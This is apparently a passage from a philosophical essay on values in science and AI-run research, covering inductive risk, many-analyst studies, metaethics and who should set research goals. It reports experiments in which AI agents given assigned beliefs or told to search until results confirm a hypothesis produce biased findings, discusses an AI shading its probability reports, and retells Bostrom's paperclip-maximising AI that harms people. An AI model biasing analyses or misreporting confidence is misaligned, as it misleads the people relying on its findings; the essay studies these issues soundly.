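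9*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest when *r* = 9*p*/(9*p* + 1 − *p*). For a true probability of 0.6, the best report is 5.4/5.8, or about 0.93. A council with a threshold of 0.9 would start demolishing flats because of this report, although it should have waited because the true probability was below its threshold. A council that had already set a low threshold because it feared missing a hazard would be counting that fear twice, once in the threshold and once in the report.

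Developers can detect this kind of distortion if they later learn which claims were true. They would find that only about 60 per cent of the claims to which the AI gave 0.93 were true. But for causal claims, they may not learn the answer for years, if ever. This check also would not show the council how the AI had reached its figure, and an AI that analyses data itself makes many more choices in reaching one.

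### Research teams that share one dataset

Researchers have tested how much such choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known case in which 29 teams studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

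*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions varied widely, but their expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted what they found. More than 95 per cent of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained even after the organisers coded every decision they could identify.

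Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed data from 71 of the teams, which had produced 1,253 estimates. Before starting work, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimates differed only slightly, at 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap to 0.085, about the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Five design choices accounted for 68 per cent of this gap. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net migration in a year).

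Borjas and Breznau think the earlier analysis missed the effect because it held the teams' design choices fixed. If ideology influences results through those choices, holding them fixed removes the effect. The same problem arose in Hu's example of hiring by referral.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of certain variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With those estimates included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the critique, explains that each of these teams was the only one in its disciplinary category, so adjusting for discipline left nothing for ideology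 to explain. It adds that the critics found no significant effect in 81 of 84 alternative models. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

The effect is best treated as unproven. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so the study could easily have missed a real effect or overstated a small one. But nobody disputes that competent teams reached different conclusions from the same data.

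### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

An experimenter can randomly assign a political outlook to an AI, which is impossible with a human researcher. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, one of which came from a randomised trial of whether AI help changes how long programmers take. They told every AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. Some analysts received a neutral prompt, while others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two further groups were told to look for supporting results, and one of these was explicitly encouraged to try different analyses until something worked.

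The share of analysts who said the data supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical group and the group most determined to confirm it. The difference was largest in the randomised trial. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses, including more than half of those from the two groups that sought confirmation, which narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Just telling analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

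Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs alone could be enough. Their four questions were about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight. For each question, they gave 20 AI agents one belief and 20 the opposite belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

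The agents' results tended to agree with their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72 per cent of the 0.028 that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams, though that comparison relies on the disputed study. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of them, and a majority passed 31.

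The logs show that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. One that expected immigration to reduce support for welfare took an early negative estimate as confirmation. Another, which expected the opposite, got almost the same estimate, suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and added more controls. The gap grew with each round, and grew again when the agents chose which model to report. This may explain why beliefs made less difference in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, where analysts did not have to fit 100 models before choosing one, though the two experiments also used different AI models.

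### Whether values have to affect the result

These experiments test whether prior commitments *do* change results. Rudner argued that value judgements *must* enter science, and he said he was not describing how scientists behave, which he left to the sociology and psychology of science. His argument depends on how serious each kind of error would be, and the experiments did not give analysts this information or vary it. Many of the assigned beliefs were also about facts rather than values, such as an agent's doubt about whether gut bacteria affect weight.

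One of Miao and colleagues' tests suggests that the influence of agents' beliefs on their results is often just a mistake. They shuffled the immigration data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposite beliefs still reached results that differed by 0.008. Anyone who knows about the shuffling can see that this difference came from the agents' choices, whatever she thinks about immigration.

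An AI can also show how far its result depends on such choices by running many analyses and reporting all of them. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. Of these, 71 per cent gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. They propose judging a published result by its "m-value", which is twice the share of acceptable analyses that lie at least as far out on the same side of the distribution. A low m-value therefore means that few acceptable analyses give such an extreme result. Of the human teams' results, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if they had been random draws from the agents' analyses. Selective reporting could explain the difference, but so could the choice of methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not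 tried.

The m-value still depends on judgement, because reviewers choose which analyses to accept, and pairs of human reviewers agreed only weakly about this. The share of analyses that gave a negative estimate, 71 per cent, is also not the probability that the effect is negative, because many analyses could share the same flaw. But reviewers can try to judge whether a method is sound without asking who would benefit from the result, and anyone who disagrees with them can repeat the calculation with a different set of analyses.

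Rudner's argument is hardest to avoid when someone wants a yes-or-no answer. An AI that tells thousands of people "yes, damp causes asthma" applies the same threshold of evidence to all of them, although a mistake would have very different consequences for a parent choosing a bedroom and a council planning a demolition. If it can give a fuller answer, it can let them set their own thresholds. For example, if it puts the probability that damp causes asthma at 0.6, it could tell each of them to treat damp as a cause if they think wrongly blaming it would be less than one and a half times as bad as wrongly ignoring it.

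## Whether what matters could itself be discovered

An AI that lets parents and councils set their own thresholds assumes that how bad each error would be is theirs to decide. But if badness is a matter of fact, as moral realists believe, they could be wrong about it, and a capable enough inquirer might correct them. The correct value of *w*, the weight that determines the choice between the zone and the repairs, might then be discoverable.

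### Moral facts as causes

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen defines naturalist moral realism as the view that objective facts make some moral claims true and that these facts are natural. This kind of realism threatens the separation claim most directly, because natural facts can be causes.

Nicholas Sturgeon argued in *Moral explanations* (1985) that moral facts can help to explain what people do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) lists some of his examples. Sturgeon thought that Midshipman Woodworth, whose job was to lead a rescue of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, acted as he did partly because he was "no damned good". He also thought that opposition to slavery grew partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. If he was right, an AI that explained the abolition of slavery without mentioning how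 bad it was would have left out a cause.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes how injustice might lead to revolt. When a society gives little weight to the interests of one group, its members tend to become dissatisfied. They may rebel if they gain resources or repression weakens. This process can begin while everyone still believes the society is just. Morale may fall and authority may become less effective before anyone thinks of complaining. The belief that the society is unjust cannot explain these early signs, because nobody holds it yet.

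One could still describe all this without the word "unjust", by saying that the society discounted some people's interests and that those people became dissatisfied. Railton would not object. Chemists can explain valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, in terms of physics without showing that valence does not exist. In his view, injustice likewise consists of natural facts and is no less real or explanatory for that. The dispute is therefore about whether injustice is the discounting of interests.

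### Harman and Sturgeon on the burning cat

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that we don't need moral facts to explain moral beliefs. A lecture handout from Harvard University (2022) gives his two examples. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "That's a proton." Someone else rounds a corner, sees young hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks, "That's wrong." To explain why the physicist saw a trail, we have to assume there was a proton. According to Pomona College, Harman thought the moral case seems to need no such assumption. The fire and the onlooker's upbringing are enough to explain her thought, whether or not the act was wrong.

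Sturgeon replied with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) summarises. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have occurred even if the assumption had been false. For the act not to have been wrong, the hoodlums would have had to do something different, such as wash the cat, and then the onlooker would not have thought it wrong. The act's wrongness therefore seems relevant to explaining her belief.

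Harman's supporters can interpret the question differently, keeping the burning cat in the example but supposing that our moral views are so mistaken that burning it is not wrong. The onlooker would still have thought it was wrong. According to Peped's *Summary*, Sturgeon answered that physical facts also fail this version of the test. If we keep the vapour trail but suppose that physicists are badly mistaken about what causes such trails, the physicist would still have thought "proton".

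Sturgeon's reply succeeds against Harman's claim that moral facts could not explain anything, but it does not show that moral facts exist, which he assumed for the sake of argument. Physicists can test their theory against rivals that predict different trails, but two people who disagree about whether cruelty to cats is wrong could make exactly the same predictions about cats, hoodlums and onlookers.

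### What a better-informed person would want for you

Railton begins with what is good for a single person. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, which Lonnie-Plus merely recognises.

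People can learn such facts without a theory. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips develops a taste for clear drinks. Railton admits that this kind of learning is unreliable and that many people never discover some of their most important interests. An AI that knew about dehydration could have told Lonnie on the first day that clear drinks would help. To do so, it would have needed to do more than predict his preferences, because he preferred milk.

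For morality, Railton asks what people would rationally approve if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Suppose an AI found that an admission sets back a child from the poorest district three times as much as it does a child from elsewhere, perhaps because her parents lose pay when they visit her. Counting interests equally would then set *w* at 3, and the repairs would score 220 against 180 for the zone. If the AI found a ratio of only 1.5, the zone would score higher, with 135 against 115. On this account, the choice between the two projects depends partly on research into how illness affects people's lives.

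A council member could accept the figure of 3 and still set *w* at 5, because she thinks the worst-off deserve extra weight. Nothing in the research shows that she is wrong. Railton acknowledges that his account presupposes a moral theory in which everyone's interests count equally, and she rejects that theory.

Her objection resembles G. E. Moore's open-question argument of 1903. Moore thought that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Naturalists reply that people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists found out. This is a good reply, but chemists had evidence about water. *Good on Twin Earth* points out that people do not defer to scientists about what "good" refers to, as they do with "water". They revise their views of what is good when they change their moral theory. An AI could therefore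 know every natural fact that makes the repairs right without knowing that these facts make them right.

### Moral knowledge from experience

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compares moral inquiry more closely with science. He suggests that moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as health, friendship, control over one's own life and the chance to make and enjoy art. They belong together because in moderation they tend to support one another, and because customs and institutions help keep them in balance. Designing a society is therefore a little like designing a car, where engineers have to balance economy, comfort and speed but can sometimes improve all three.

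Boyd thinks ethics relies on observation, as science does, and he counts sympathy and introspection as forms of it. He treats history as a series of experiments, and thinks people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after they had tried limited forms of democracy. He also argues that evolution makes moral knowledge easier to explain than scientific knowledge, because creatures like us could be expected to recognise many of their own and others' needs.

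Boyd does not claim that every moral question has an answer. The goods in the cluster can conflict, and its definition may not determine how to weigh them. Suppose the facts ruled out any weight below 1.5 or above 4 but did not favour any weight in between. Since the projects tie at *w* = 2, even a perfect moral inquirer would have to leave the choice between the zone and the repairs to the council.

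### Reasons that no causal inquiry could find

Other realists think moral facts are not natural facts. An essay in Boston Review illustrates the difficulty with a stone. If someone says a falling stone ought to hit the ground in three seconds, they only mean it probably will, and the stone has done nothing wrong if it does not. The "ought" in "we ought not to harm children" seems different, and it is hard to see where in nature it could be.

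The best-known recent defence of this view is Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit thought that facts about reasons are neither natural facts nor causes, and that we discover them by reflection, somewhat as we discover truths in mathematics. In an earlier book he imagined a man who cares about his future as most people do, except that he is indifferent to whatever happens to him on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day. He has made no factual mistake, so more information might not change his mind. On Railton's account, the agony might then be no worse for him than the mild pain. Parfit thought the man has a strong reason to avoid the agony, whatever he wants.

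This position supports separating causal explanation from judgement about goals, because it treats the study of causes and the study of reasons as different activities. But it also implies that the question of which goals matter has an answer. An AI that only explained causes would not know that answer, but it might find out if it were also good at reflection.

The main difficulty is explaining how facts that cause nothing could influence what anyone believes. Parfit's comparison with mathematics helps, since numbers cause nothing either. But mathematicians can usually settle disagreements by proof, while moral philosophers often cannot. Parfit took disagreement seriously, and argued that under ideal conditions people would come to hold nearly the same moral beliefs.

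### Expressivism

Expressivists deny that moral judgements describe facts. Franco, in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, traces an early version of this view to C. L. Stevenson, who argued in 1937 that people use "good" mainly to express approval and encourage others to share it. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. In the second kind, one person favours something, another opposes it, and each wants to change the other's attitude. Facts can help to end such a disagreement by influencing people's attitudes, not by proving those attitudes mistaken.

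In *The Fact/Value Distinction and the Social Sciences*, Jacobs (2013) says that later versions are more plausible. R. M. Hare added that someone who calls an act wrong must be willing to apply the same judgement to everyone in similar circumstances. Simon Blackburn went further and wanted to keep nearly everything that realists say. On his view, people can speak of real obligations and be mistaken about them, but they are not describing "an independent aspect of reality".

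Jacobs, who prefers realism, thinks that words such as "courage" are a problem for expressivists. He cites Philippa Foot, whose argument resembles Putnam's about "cruel". The philosopher Peter Geach raised another problem, about sentences with "if". Someone who says "if the council ought to repair the homes, it ought to borrow the money" has not expressed approval of the repairs, yet "ought" seems to mean the same as when she says that the council ought to repair them. Conditional value judgements have this form, so an expressivist who wants an AI to make them needs to explain what the "if" clause means.

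### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street accepts that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do, but denies that reasons are independent of what they value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she began from the observation that evolution has greatly influenced human values. For example, nearly everyone thinks that we have reason to protect our children, and ancestors who were disposed to protect theirs left more descendants. A realist who believes in independent moral facts has to say how evolution is related to them:

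- If evolution took no account of these facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them.
- If evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise these facts, the realist is offering a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. Protecting children helped people to leave descendants whether or not there was an independent reason to do it.

Street concluded that value depends on our attitudes. On her constructivist view, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts. An AI could still discover that a council member's choice of *w* was wrong, by showing that it conflicted with other things she valued more. But if her values were unusual but consistent, there would be no further fact for the AI to find.

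Boyd's claim about evolution is a partial answer. Creatures that could not tell when they were hungry or injured would not have survived, so it is no coincidence that people can recognise needs. This explains how we know what people need, but it does not explain why goodness consists in satisfying needs. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Street objected that another community's word for "good" could have referred to a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose sense was better. The philosopher Timothy Williamson replied in 2025 that both communities might then be stating mind-independent truths about different things. This seems right, but it would not help a council deciding which of the two properties to pursue.

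### What is left of the value-free ideal

These disputes affect the value-free ideal because some of its best-known defenders relied on one side of them. Franco argues that Hempel, Nagel and the philosopher Herbert Feigl held views like Stevenson's, on which value judgements express approval or commitment. Feigl thought that scientists share methods for settling disagreements about facts, whereas people with different ultimate goals may have to rely on persuasion, compromise, separation or coercion. If value judgements are neither true nor false, scientists have a clear reason to keep them out of the assessment of evidence.

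Nagel claimed that his position did not depend on any theory of what moral judgements are. In 1974 Robert Alexander replied that this was "clearly incorrect". If naturalists are right that moral properties are natural ones, some factual statements entail value judgements. Franco illustrates the point with Foot's example of rudeness. If behaviour counts as rude whenever it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, a sociologist who establishes that someone's behaviour caused offence in this way has also established that it was rude.

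Alexander nevertheless thought that science could remain neutral, because a scientist's job is to describe, explain and predict. A value judgement that follows from her findings either adds approval, which her job does not require, or repeats a factual claim she has already made. Franco objects that this overlooks inductive risk. He draws on James Leach, who argued against Levi that believing something disposes people to act on it. But this objection concerns when to accept an explanation. It does not show that the explanation itself must contain a value judgement, so Alexander's argument still seems to hold for the content of explanations.

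If value judgements can be true or false, it is less obvious that values would corrupt science. *A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science* (Franco, 2024) describes how Rudner and others argued that scientists must make value judgements, then called for a "science of ethics" to put those judgements on a sound basis. More recently, Elizabeth Anderson has argued that emotional experience can be evidence for or against a value judgement. Audrey Yap worries that people could then call a prejudice objectively true if they found some empirical support for it. Franco notes that Yap also mentions a view on which respect for women's autonomy should be a basic commitment.

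Even if Anderson is right, Sober's conclusion still holds. Nobody can work out whether damp causes childhood asthma from knowing that asthma is bad. The ideal survives only as a rule against scientists believing a causal claim because they would like it to be true. Realists and expressivists can both accept this rule, and it does not imply that scientists should avoid studying what matters.

### Knowing what matters without caring

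Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), implies that an AI might not pursue what matters even if it discovered it. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's famous example, which Heylighen retells in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything into paperclips, including people, and never questions whether paperclips are worth making.

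Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. This view, judgement internalism, suggests an argument against Bostrom:

- A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover moral truths and sincerely judge that they are true.
- Sincere moral judgements motivate.
- A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore have some motivation to act morally.

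The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh the motivation. Bostrom also pointed out that a system might plan very well but lack something else it needs to understand moral facts. If an AI could correctly list every wrong act but did not care, an internalist would have to say that the list did not express sincere moral judgements. Describing the list that way would not make the AI any safer.

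Naturalists such as Boyd and Railton reject internalism anyway. Railton describes a character called Knave, based on one of Hume's, who agrees that his attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Knave uses his understanding of justice to plan his frauds, because he needs to know which people really are just. Boyd thinks that most people who are indifferent to morality have a gap in their moral understanding, because humans normally work out how others are faring by sympathy, which also makes them care. But he adds that this is a fact about human psychology. A con artist can use a theory of how people think instead of sympathy, and so could a nonhuman system.

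Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks a system without values could not tell which of countless possibilities were relevant, and so would never finish searching them. He may be right that a useful model has to learn what people consider important. But he also says that a model's goals come from its users' prompts, which suggests that the same knowledge can serve very different goals. The thesis is also about what is possible, so it could be true even if every language model had good values.

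### What an AI's moral judgement would be evidence of

Suppose a language model concludes that *w* should be above 2, and nine other models agree. What this shows depends partly on which account of value is correct. For Boyd or Railton, the conclusion could be evidence about human needs, because many people who wrote the training text described illness, poverty and what helped them. For Parfit, it would be a reason for people to assess the model's argument themselves. An expressivist would take it mainly as a sign of attitudes common among the writers and the developers, though she could share those attitudes and call the conclusion correct. For Street, it would show at most what follows from the values the model had learned, and would be relevant to what a council member ought to do only if she shared enough of those values.

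Agreement among the models adds little if they learned from the same text. Suppose *w* has a right value, which is equally likely beforehand to be above or below 2, and each model has a 70 per cent chance of being on the correct side. If ten models all put *w* above 2 and their errors were independent, the odds that they were right would be about 4,800 to 1. If they had all absorbed the same opinion, the odds would be 7 to 3, the same as for one model.

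Boyd thinks that sixteenth-century writers accepted the divine right of kings because it served kings and aristocrats. Models trained only on those writers' books might all endorse the doctrine, but their agreement would show little except what was in the books. It would be more impressive if the models rejected the doctrine because of what the same books recorded about the lives of ordinary people. Boyd could then say that the models had discovered something the writers missed, though Street could reply that they had only worked out what the writers' other values implied.

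## Who should choose the goals if an AI could judge them well

Suppose that moral realists are right, that *w* ought to be 3, and that an AI has found this out. At that weight, the repairs are the better project. The council could adopt the AI's weight and start work, or it could choose its own weight, perhaps a worse one. Some people would tell the council to choose for itself because they doubt that an AI can judge goals at all. Others would give the same advice even if the AI judged goals better than anyone.

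### Whether an AI cannot choose or should not

In November 2026, John Palfrey, president of the American charity the MacArthur Foundation, took the first view in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. He wrote that AI is good at recognising patterns but cannot "decide which questions are worth asking". His examples of questions that people must answer for themselves were which policies could reduce political polarisation, how a democracy should balance surveillance against civil liberty, and what justice requires of an unequal society. He argued that pattern recognition cannot solve these problems because none has a single solution.

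Palfrey's first example is mostly a causal question, which an AI might answer well. The other two are about goals, but if they have no single solution, people cannot find one either. If by "cannot" he means only that an AI would choose badly, he is making a prediction that could turn out to be false. He also argues that democracy needs citizens to take part. This is a reason why an AI *should not* choose, and it would apply even if the AI chose well.

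The political philosopher David Estlund gives this second view a general form in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's condition comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

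Caplan has a point if everyone can see who knows best. But a council member who sets *w* at 5 denies that the AI knows best, and no trial could show her that the right figure is 3. Telling her to obey because the AI is right would assume what she disputes.

### Kitcher on which truths matter

The argument that people should choose what science studies owes much to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he says that science seeks significant truths and that significance depends on context. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who uses excellent methods to count every letter "e" in a university library. The count might be accurate, but hardly anyone would want to know it.

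Kitcher represents significance with graphs whose arrows show how one question makes another worth asking. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might have been a clue to the cause. Once they had found the bacterium, that question stopped mattering, although its answer was still true. Some questions at the top of a graph, such as how to keep people healthy, come from practical needs. Others, such as what dinosaurs were like, come from curiosity.

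Kitcher then asks how a society should choose among significant questions. He rejects simple majority voting, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because people who knew little about the options would probably neglect important research. He imagines a better procedure:

- Representatives of every viewpoint learn what each line of research might reveal and why it might matter. Their preferences are now "tutored".
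- They explain these preferences to one another and draw up a list of outcomes that they want from research, with a weight for each. They vote if they cannot agree.
- Disinterested experts estimate how likely each project is to deliver those outcomes.
- An arbitrator combines the weights and probabilities to find the best set of projects for each possible budget.
- The representatives choose a budget and a set of projects.

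The representatives also set moral limits on how researchers may work. In decision theory terms, they supply the utilities and the experts supply the probabilities, so an AI could replace the experts and the arbitrator without choosing any goals.

Kitcher did not want anyone to hold these discussions, because he thought they would be costly and go badly among real people. On his account, science is "well-ordered" if its priorities match what the imagined representatives would choose, however a society sets those priorities. Magnus speculates that a benevolent central office might be the best way to achieve this match. An AI that could predict the outcome of ideal deliberation might do the same, so Kitcher's 2001 ideal does not itself require people to set the priorities.

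### Keeping direction with accountable people

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, do require it. They assume that AI outperforms people at the main work of science, making fewer errors, showing less bias and needing less time, so that their argument will not expire as AI improves. The assumption concerns competence only, and they leave open whether AI would act on human values. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding, shared across a community and pursued for human ends. From this they derive a test with two parts:

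- **Human understanding:** researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in their field could still explain the results, defend them and challenge them without its help, and will not lose the skills that this takes.
- **Human direction:** judgements about which questions matter, and what findings mean for human ends, stay with accountable people.

Research can pass one part and fail the other. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, many with proofs that a computer can check. Even if mathematicians had chosen every problem, Heidari and Mohseni would count these results as verified but not understood until people could explain why they hold. Conversely, an AI might choose all of a laboratory's questions and explain the answers so well that the researchers fully understood them.

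Heidari and Mohseni think the people affected by research, and the institutions that represent them, should control its goals and uses, while researchers should control hypotheses, methods and interpretation. In the city, families and the council would decide that childhood asthma deserved study, and researchers would decide how to study it. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this division is unclear when a choice of method depends on how bad an error would be, as with the hospital records that might describe either asthma or bronchitis. They think the two groups should sometimes make such choices together.

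Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to answer for each research question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They ask for this because nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a question or just accepted the first one on an AI's list, and these conditions are easier to check. They think current AI systems cannot fill this role because nobody can sanction an AI as they would a colleague and it has no reputation to lose, though they allow that this might change.

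Their own paper shows how hard it can be to draw the line. Heidari discloses that Anthropic's Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test and that she adopted it with minor changes. She had decided herself to call the second part "human direction", and she and Mohseni take responsibility for the result. This meets their standard, though a reader cannot tell how different the test would have been without Claude.

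They also consider the objection that an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could choose research questions better than people do. They grant the premise, and welcome AI systems that aggregate people's preferences and propose research agendas. But they deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. A community decides what it cares about by deliberating, and an AI's choice would bypass that deliberation even if it was right. Similarly, they argue, if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

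### Testing the election analogy

Suppose first that values exist before anyone deliberates. Every resident has a settled view, and the AI predicts every vote correctly. Its announcement and the vote would lead to the same decision, but the residents would have authorised that decision only if they had voted. A friend who can predict that you would lend her your car still needs to ask. The analogy is persuasive about the need for permission, but it gives no reason to expect a worse decision from the AI.

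This argument is less persuasive for research, because citizens rarely vote on what scientists study. An AI that replaced an unelected funding committee would not be overriding a vote.

Knowing everyone's preferences also may not be enough to make a choice. Suppose the city can afford to study one possible cause of asthma, and three equally large groups of residents rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
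| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Damp | Exhaust | Stoves |
| Group B | Exhaust | Stoves | Damp |
| Group C | Stoves | Damp | Exhaust |

Two of the three groups prefer studying damp to studying exhaust, two prefer exhaust to stoves, and two prefer stoves to damp. Whichever study the AI recommended, two-thirds of the residents would prefer one of the others. To choose one, the AI could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, but the option left until last would always win. An election avoids this problem only because people agree on its rules beforehand. Kitcher acknowledges that procedures like his can give odd results in such cases, though he hopes they are rare.

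Now suppose people form their values partly by deliberating. A resident arrives at a public meeting thinking that *w* should be 1. She hears a mother describe losing a day's pay at every hospital visit, and leaves thinking it should be 3. If the council had skipped the meeting and acted on the AI's prediction of this change, she would be living under a policy she still opposed, and would never have heard the reason that would have changed her mind. The AI could tell her the reason, but it would then be helping her deliberate instead of doing it for her. Heidari and Mohseni's argument is strongest here, because the resident is worse off even though the prediction is correct.

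There might not be a single outcome to predict, either. Magnus points out that people respond to information differently depending on the order in which they hear it, and that a lesson's power to excite students may depend on whether it comes before or after lunch. He concludes that ideal deliberation would not produce one definite agenda for basic research. An AI would have to decide which of many possible discussions to simulate and use, and it could not choose between them just by predicting their outcomes. Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, also objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's procedure would recommend, so it cannot serve as a benchmark.

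Accidents of this kind also weaken the case for deliberation. If the order of speakers determines whether the city studies damp or exhaust, the result does not show what residents cared about all along. Its authority would have to come from the fair chance residents had to speak and vote.

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that some benefits of democracy, such as self-government and the effects of taking part on citizens' characters, require a real procedure rather than an imagined one. People also defend democracy on the grounds that it tends to produce better decisions. Keren notes that if we could get equally good decisions by working out what an imagined democracy would choose, that would be a powerful argument against holding real votes. He thought we were too bad at such predictions for this to matter. If an AI were good at them, democracy's defenders would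 have to rely mainly on the benefits of taking part.

### The costs of keeping people in charge

Few people get those benefits from science as it works now. Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from those affected. Keren describes the "10/90 gap", the claim that only 10 per cent of the money for health research goes to diseases that cause 90 per cent of the global disease burden. In 1998 a committee considered the charge that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, cared more about scientists' curiosity than about patients. According to American Scientist, the committee called for more public input but also defended the status quo.

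An AI that asked millions of patients what they needed, and ranked research projects accordingly, might serve them much better than such a committee. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the failings of present practice are a reason to make deliberation more inclusive. But people with neglected diseases cannot benefit from an inclusive process that nobody has set up, so the fair comparison is between the AI and whoever would otherwise decide. Even if deliberation takes place, it may not favour them. Kitcher believed that well-ordered science would not make the worst-off even worse off, but *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, asks why we should expect his procedure to have this result.

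Deliberation also takes time. Suppose an AI recommends the repairs, and the council could start them at once but spends a year consulting residents first. If the residents also choose the repairs, the delay leads to 80 admissions that the repairs would have prevented. If they choose the zone and every admission counts the same, the zone prevents 40 more admissions a year than the repairs would, so it must run for two years to make up for the delay. Delaying a cure that saves thousands of lives a year would do far more harm.

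Heidari and Mohseni answer a version of this objection. Doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for over a century and still do with lithium. In an emergency, researchers could let AI carry out and interpret the research. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically, the researchers would have to disclose what they had done, and the results would have to get priority for later study. But this exception suspends only the requirement that people understand the research. They would still have to choose the goals, so it would not save the time they spend choosing.

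They limit that drawback by reserving full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do, and letting AI make many routine choices by standards that people have set. This seems sensible, though somebody must still decide which choices are routine. The council might also start acting on the AI's recommendation while the consultation continues, if it can easily reverse the decision. For example, it could suspend a low-emission zone after a year, but it could not recover money spent on repairs.

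### Taking an AI's word about right and wrong

A council that keeps the final vote can still adopt the AI's view of *w* when it votes. Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer to others on moral questions. Most of us readily accept a doctor's word about lungs, but it seems odd for someone to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend said so. Alison Hills, discussing a similar case, thinks that such a person may know that eating meat is wrong but lacks moral understanding, because they cannot explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for similar cases.

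David Enoch defends moral deference by arguing that if someone knows another person's moral judgement is more reliable than her own and ignores it, she increases the risk that she will wrong somebody. Suppose the council has neglected the poorest district three times, each time ignoring an AI's objections and later regretting the neglect. Its members would have good reason to take a fourth objection seriously, even if they could not see what was wrong with their plan.

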